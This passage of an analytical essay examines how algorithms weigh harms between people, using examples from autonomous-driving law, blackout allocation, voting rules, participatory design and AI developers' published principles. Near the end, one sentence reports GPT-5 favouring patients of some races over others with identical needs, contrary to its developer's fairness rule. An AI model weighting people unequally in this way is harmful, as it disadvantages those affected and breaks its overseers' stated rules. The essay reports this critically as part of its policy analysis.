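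Germany put some of this into law in 2021. The Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz) gives human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, a self-driving car may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act doesn't define those characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law.

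The act also doesn't clearly settle whether the number of lives at stake may count. Kriebitz and colleagues think it probably follows the commission and Germany's constitutional court in refusing to offset lives against one another. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the act does not explicitly prohibit counting them. A ban of this kind therefore restricts the harm weight but may not settle whether group size can influence the decision.

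The ban would stop a carmaker from programming its cars to count harm to young people more heavily. It would probably also stop the carmaker from doing this for rich people, though wealth isn't on the commission's list. Outside traffic, the same ban could exclude too much. Equal consideration requires a utility's software to take account of a resident who depends on a breathing machine, which it couldn't do if it had to ignore everyone's physical constitution.

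### Sharing out risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote driving software that leaves out age, gender and quality of life. It plans in four steps, which it repeats continually:

1. Generate many possible paths. For each path, estimate every road user's risk, which is the chance of a collision multiplied by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1.
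2. Set aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative.
3. Score the remaining paths by risk, travel time and comfort.
4. Follow the path with the lowest score.

The risk part of the score combines four principles:

$$J = w_B B + w_E E + w_M M - w_B R$$

Here *B* is the average risk, *E* is the average difference between two road users' risks, and *M* reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *R* is a deduction for road users who are responsible for the danger. Each *w* is the weight given to a principle rather than to a person.

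Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, while another gives them 0.03 and 0.035. The first path has the lower average risk, 0.03 against 0.0325. But the gap between the two people's risks is 0.04 on the first path and 0.005 on the second. If average risk and equality have the same weight, and we ignore the other two principles, the car takes the second path.

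Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights on the principles they tested. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic couldn't react to the car. They compared their ethical software with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about the same risk under both versions, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less under the ethical one. In the collisions that occurred, harm to other road users was similar under both versions, but there were few collisions to compare.

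The comparison is relevant to economic weight because passengers are customers. They have reason to prefer a car that protects them above all else, so carmakers have an incentive to sell one. Selfish software, which gives full weight to the people in the car and none to anyone else, needs no information about anyone's wealth. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) warns that software which minimises risk only from the car's perspective may even increase the risk to others.

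Some characteristics that go with wealth remain in the ethical version. It estimates harm partly from how sharply a crash would change a vehicle's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B} \times v_{\text{closing}}$$

where *m* is a vehicle's mass and *v*<sub>closing</sub> is the speed at which the two approach each other. In a head-on crash at 50 kilometres an hour each, a 1,000-kilogram car changes speed by about 67 kilometres an hour and a 2,000-kilogram car by about 33. The software therefore expects more harm in the lighter car, which is consistent with equal weights. It also assigns heavier vehicles some responsibility for the danger they bring to the road, which slightly reduces the weight on their occupants' risk.

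If richer people tend to drive heavier cars, a car's mass is partly a proxy for wealth, and counting it against the driver tends to disadvantage the rich. It also disadvantages a plumber who drives an old van. A manufacturer of heavy cars could lobby to remove the responsibility term, and a ban on using personal characteristics wouldn't prevent that.

A proxy can just as easily favour the rich. Suppose the city's utility removes income from its software but multiplies harm by 1.5 in homes with an electric-car charger. If 80 percent of Q's residents and 20 percent of P's live in such homes, the average weight is 1.4 in Q and 1.1 in P. Cutting off Q now scores 7,000 and cutting off P scores 6,600, so the software cuts off P. The hospital program that used predicted cost failed similarly, although its developers had left race out of the data.

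Floor area, postcode and electricity use can all reveal income, so banning more variables doesn't solve the problem. It is more effective to let auditors see income but hide it from the software that makes the decision. Auditors need income data to check whether equally harmed residents of rich and poor areas get the same treatment. However, somebody then has to hold sensitive data that the ban was partly meant to keep out of the system.

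### Harm floors

A harm floor is a limit below which no person's or group's welfare may be pushed, whatever the total gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for the highest weighted sum of welfare that keeps every person's welfare *U* at or above a floor *b*. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum with adjusted weights:

$$\sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)\, U_i, \quad \text{where } \eta_i \geq 0 \text{ and } \eta_i (U_i - b_i) = 0$$

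The extra weight η (eta) is zero for anyone who ends up above the floor. Only people who would otherwise fall below it can get any.

Return to the year with sixty shortages, in which each blackout does 1 unit of harm to every affected resident. Adding up harms would cut off P every time. The city could instead limit how much harm any resident suffers in a year:

| Most harm allowed per resident | Blackouts in P | Blackouts in Q | Total harm | Average per resident |
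|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 60 | 0 | 60,000 | 10 |
| 50 units | 50 | 10 | 100,000 | 16.7 |
| 40 units | 40 | 20 | 140,000 | 23.3 |
| 30 units | 30 | 30 | 180,000 | 30 |

With a limit of 40, the extra weight on P's residents is 4. Each of them then counts as 5 and each resident of Q as 1, so one more blackout in either district adds 5,000 units of weighted harm. Lowering the limit by 1 unit spares each of P's residents one blackout but raises total unweighted harm by 4,000 units. The average resident suffers more than twice as much harm as without the limit, which is a large increase for protecting a sixth of the population. The increase would be much smaller if the districts were closer in size.

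P can't increase its extra weight by hiring a lobbyist, because the weight depends on how much its residents suffer, but the residents can exaggerate their suffering. If they convince the city that each blackout does them 2 units of harm, they reach the limit of 40 after twenty blackouts, and Q has to take the other forty. A floor therefore depends on a trustworthy measure of harm at least as much as a plain sum does.

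A floor can also be impossible to keep. With sixty blackouts to share out, no schedule can hold everyone to 25. The highest floor that is always possible is the one set by Rawls's maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as they can be. Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest that nobody should do worse than if the system chose at random, or that nobody should lose more than a fixed share of the most they could have gained.

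They tried several welfare floors, using the preferences of the 2,387 people in their chatbot data. Nobody fell below the floors, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. A floor is meant to do this, but it can be dangerous when welfare is defined by preferences, because someone who is content only when a chatbot insults other people could get extra weight for that wish.

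A less strict version lets people bear a loss if the public gains enough from it. Each person's loss, multiplied by 1 − γ (gamma), may not exceed the average gain multiplied by γ. Suppose the city starts with thirty blackouts in each district. Moving one from Q to P harms each resident of P by 1 unit and benefits the average city resident by two-thirds of a unit. The city may not move any blackouts if γ is below 0.6, but it may move all thirty once γ reaches 0.6. A group could therefore change the outcome by shifting γ only slightly.

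### Votes in which lying doesn't pay

Voting by side avoids the problem of exaggeration because it is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof rules as menus. Everyone else's answers determine which outcomes are available to a person, and the rule picks the one that person's own answer ranks highest. Lying doesn't change which outcomes are available, so it can't get them a better one.

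The system can put each question to a separate vote and record only which side each person takes. Extra support for an option must never make it less likely to win, and a unanimous choice must always win. Majority voting meets both conditions, and so does letting one randomly drawn person decide.

Ignoring how much people stand to lose reduces total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how far a lottery with equal chances fell short of the highest possible total. The shortfall was 15.7 percent for kidney allocation, 26.0 percent for chatbot answers, 31.0 percent for food donations and 41.8 percent for trolley problems. It was larger where majorities were narrower.

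The guarantee also covers only people acting alone. Suppose three equally large neighbourhoods, A, B and C, vote on two exemptions from blackouts. The first benefits each resident of A by 10 units and harms each resident of B and C by 6. The second does the same for B, at the expense of A and C. If people vote honestly, both proposals lose by two to one. But if A and B agree to support each other's exemption, both pass, and each resident of A and B gains 4 units while each resident of C loses 12.

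Any single voter in A would do better to break the deal and vote against B's exemption, so keeping people to it takes organisation. The rule therefore protects against individual liars but still gives well-organised groups an advantage. A limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting, such as the one Kim and colleagues proposed, would reduce that advantage.

The guarantee also doesn't cover who gets to vote. The designer must fix each person's chance of being drawn in the lottery before anyone answers. If Q persuades the designer to recruit more people from Q, its residents can answer every question truthfully and still get their way.

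### Weights chosen in the open

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let the people involved choose these shares. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that hand it out. An algorithm recommended which organisation should get each donation, trading off need against driving distance. Each participant built a computer model of their own judgement. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined their rankings into a recommendation for staff.

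Participants also decided how much each group's models should count. They gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the vote, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Donors got the smallest share, although the service depends on their food. In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently.

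The people who eat the food had no share of the vote. Recipient organisations could speak for them, but a food pantry also has its own interests, such as deliveries that suit its opening hours. The staff's 46 percent is harder to judge. Staff know the service best, but they also run it, and they needed only one other group's support for a majority. The figure is at least visible to anyone who objects to it. These percentages are also each group's share of the decision, not the weight given to harms that group suffers.

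*Who Should We Listen to More?* describes a similar setting for training chatbots. Human feedback is expensive, so developers sometimes have an AI model guess what people would prefer. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study whose guesses to replace with real answers when there is money for only some of them. Their program estimates the value of asking a person one more question as roughly

$$\text{error removed} \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

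where *U* is how accurately the data already represent that person, *w* is the person's priority and ρ (rho) controls how much the program favours people whom the data represent badly. With ρ at −5, someone with a *U* of 0.75 gets about 1.6 times the weight of someone at 0.85. A developer can also double *w* for any chosen group, which matters more than that gap.

In tests on simulated people, doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of them, with ρ at 1, gave that group more than a third of the questions. That group's data became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, but average accuracy fell. The effect on finished models was much smaller. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of settings, each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points.

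Their example of a priority group is students who want a tutor to guide them with questions instead of giving short answers. A company could use the same setting for users with disabilities or for the users who pay the most, since the formula contains only a list of names and a number. Publishing the setting wouldn't stop a company from favouring the users who pay the most, but the company would have to give a reason.

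### What developers write down

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are. The constitution doesn't assign numbers to these factors, so an outsider can't check Claude's choices against stated weights. Anthropic says clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but it relies mainly on judgement because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw.

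Anthropic also tells Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help equally with one about Anthropic. In the 2025 revisions of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. It also tells them not to favour or disfavour people based on protected characteristics or proxies for them.

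These commitments block the most obvious kind of favouritism, but Anthropic's exception for harm to itself could still favour prominent people. Suppose the same mistake would hurt a celebrity and an unknown person equally, but only the celebrity could sue or start a scandal. Counting the company's losses makes the mistake about the celebrity worse overall, even if both people have a harm weight of 1. Meta's protection of prominent accounts grew out of a similar concern. A company could prevent this favouritism by excluding its own losses whenever a model compares harms to other people.

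Written instructions also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. GPT-5 favoured Black and Indigenous patients over white patients with the same stated needs, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on fairness. An auditor still has to measure the weights a model applies.

The companies can also rewrite these documents. Anthropic says its more detailed guidelines for Claude should never conflict with the constitution. This rule limits quiet exceptions, but Anthropic controls both documents. The blogger thezvi begins *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* with how and when the constitution will be amended, calling this the first question one asks about any constitution.

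### Power for whoever sets the rules

Someone has to choose the settings for every device described here: the barred characteristics, the floor, the voting shares and the priority group. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that such settings "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but argue that developers already exercise this power when they decide who labels a model's answers, and that writing the settings down lets others contest them.

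Letting society choose the settings by adding up everyone's views is circular, as Baum (2024) explains in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, because a designer must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A designer can abuse each choice, for example by counting only allies, asking loaded questions or drawing district boundaries to suit one side. People outside the design team can interfere too. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everybody who disagrees with them, so a system that follows the values of living people adopts the killer's values.

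The German commission shows how hard it is to judge such a body from its membership. Its 14 members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of a motorists' club, but nobody listed as representing cyclists or pedestrians. Yet in its rules, the commission told carmakers to minimize the risk to vulnerable road users and forbade them to sacrifice bystanders for the people who create the risk. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission and a consumer advocate sat on it, which may help explain these protections.

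In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against the usual remedy for expert rule, which is to give the public more say. He thinks that many decisions about AI don't exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval, and that existing governments and regulators already cover much of the rest. In his view, broad participation takes time and money, which can create injustice because some people can spare far more of both. Participants may also overlook moral problems, and wider participation is often the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

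In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view. They argue against leaving the matter to governments because AI companies act faster, know more about their systems and operate across borders. They don't want the public to decide everything, but they argue that the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, the people affected can't easily opt out, and the stakes justify the effort of involving them. Deciding which district loses electricity meets all three conditions, whereas choosing the colour of the utility's warning messages meets none.

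Ovadya and colleagues also distinguish levels of power. At level 0 an authority decides alone, and at level 1 the public advises it. At level 2 a public process writes the decision, which the authority can change only by a procedure set in advance. At level 3 the decisions are binding, and at level 4 certain events trigger the process automatically. At level 5 the public process also controls how and when such decisions take place. They place the Meta Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at level 4 and its advice on general policy at level 1. The board isn't designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't by itself make a decision democratic.

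Most projects stay near the bottom of the scale. An article on the OECD's AI site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 attempts to involve people in designing AI, the vast majority of which only consulted them on narrow details. Even where participants had more influence, control often returned to the builders after launch. The article also reports that a project in Malawi spent more on travel, translation and payments to participants than a typical AI development budget allows, which supports Himmelreich's point about resources.

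Drawing participants by lot, which Ovadya and colleagues favour, stops organised groups such as Q's association from filling the room with trained speakers, but larger groups still have an advantage. A panel of 60 that matches the city's population has 50 members from Q and 10 from P. The panel would protect P better by choosing a general rule, such as a limit on the harm any resident may suffer, than by voting on each blackout. Himmelreich's objections are strong against asking the public to settle every technical number, but weaker against asking it to settle a few general rules for officials to apply.

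Whoever sets the weights, some simpler arrangements make that power easier to check. The German commission wanted guidance on programming cars to be public, as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. For harm weights, a city would also have to publish the head count and the unit of measurement, since either can cancel the effect of equal weights. But publication lets lobbyists see which number to try to change. It can also make roads more dangerous if pedestrians step out because they know a car will stop for them. Kriebitz and colleagues note that German law does not resolve this tension between transparency and safety.

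Officials should also record the reason for each departure from equal weights in enough detail for outsiders to apply the power-removed test and its two further checks.

Review dates help with concessions to threats. Each review gives lobbyists another chance, so the weights should return to equal after a year unless the council votes to renew the concessions.

Appeals let people correct mistakes about their own losses, but those with time and lawyers will use them most. If an appeal from Q about breathing machines succeeds, the utility should therefore have to check for the same mistake in P, even if nobody there has appealed.
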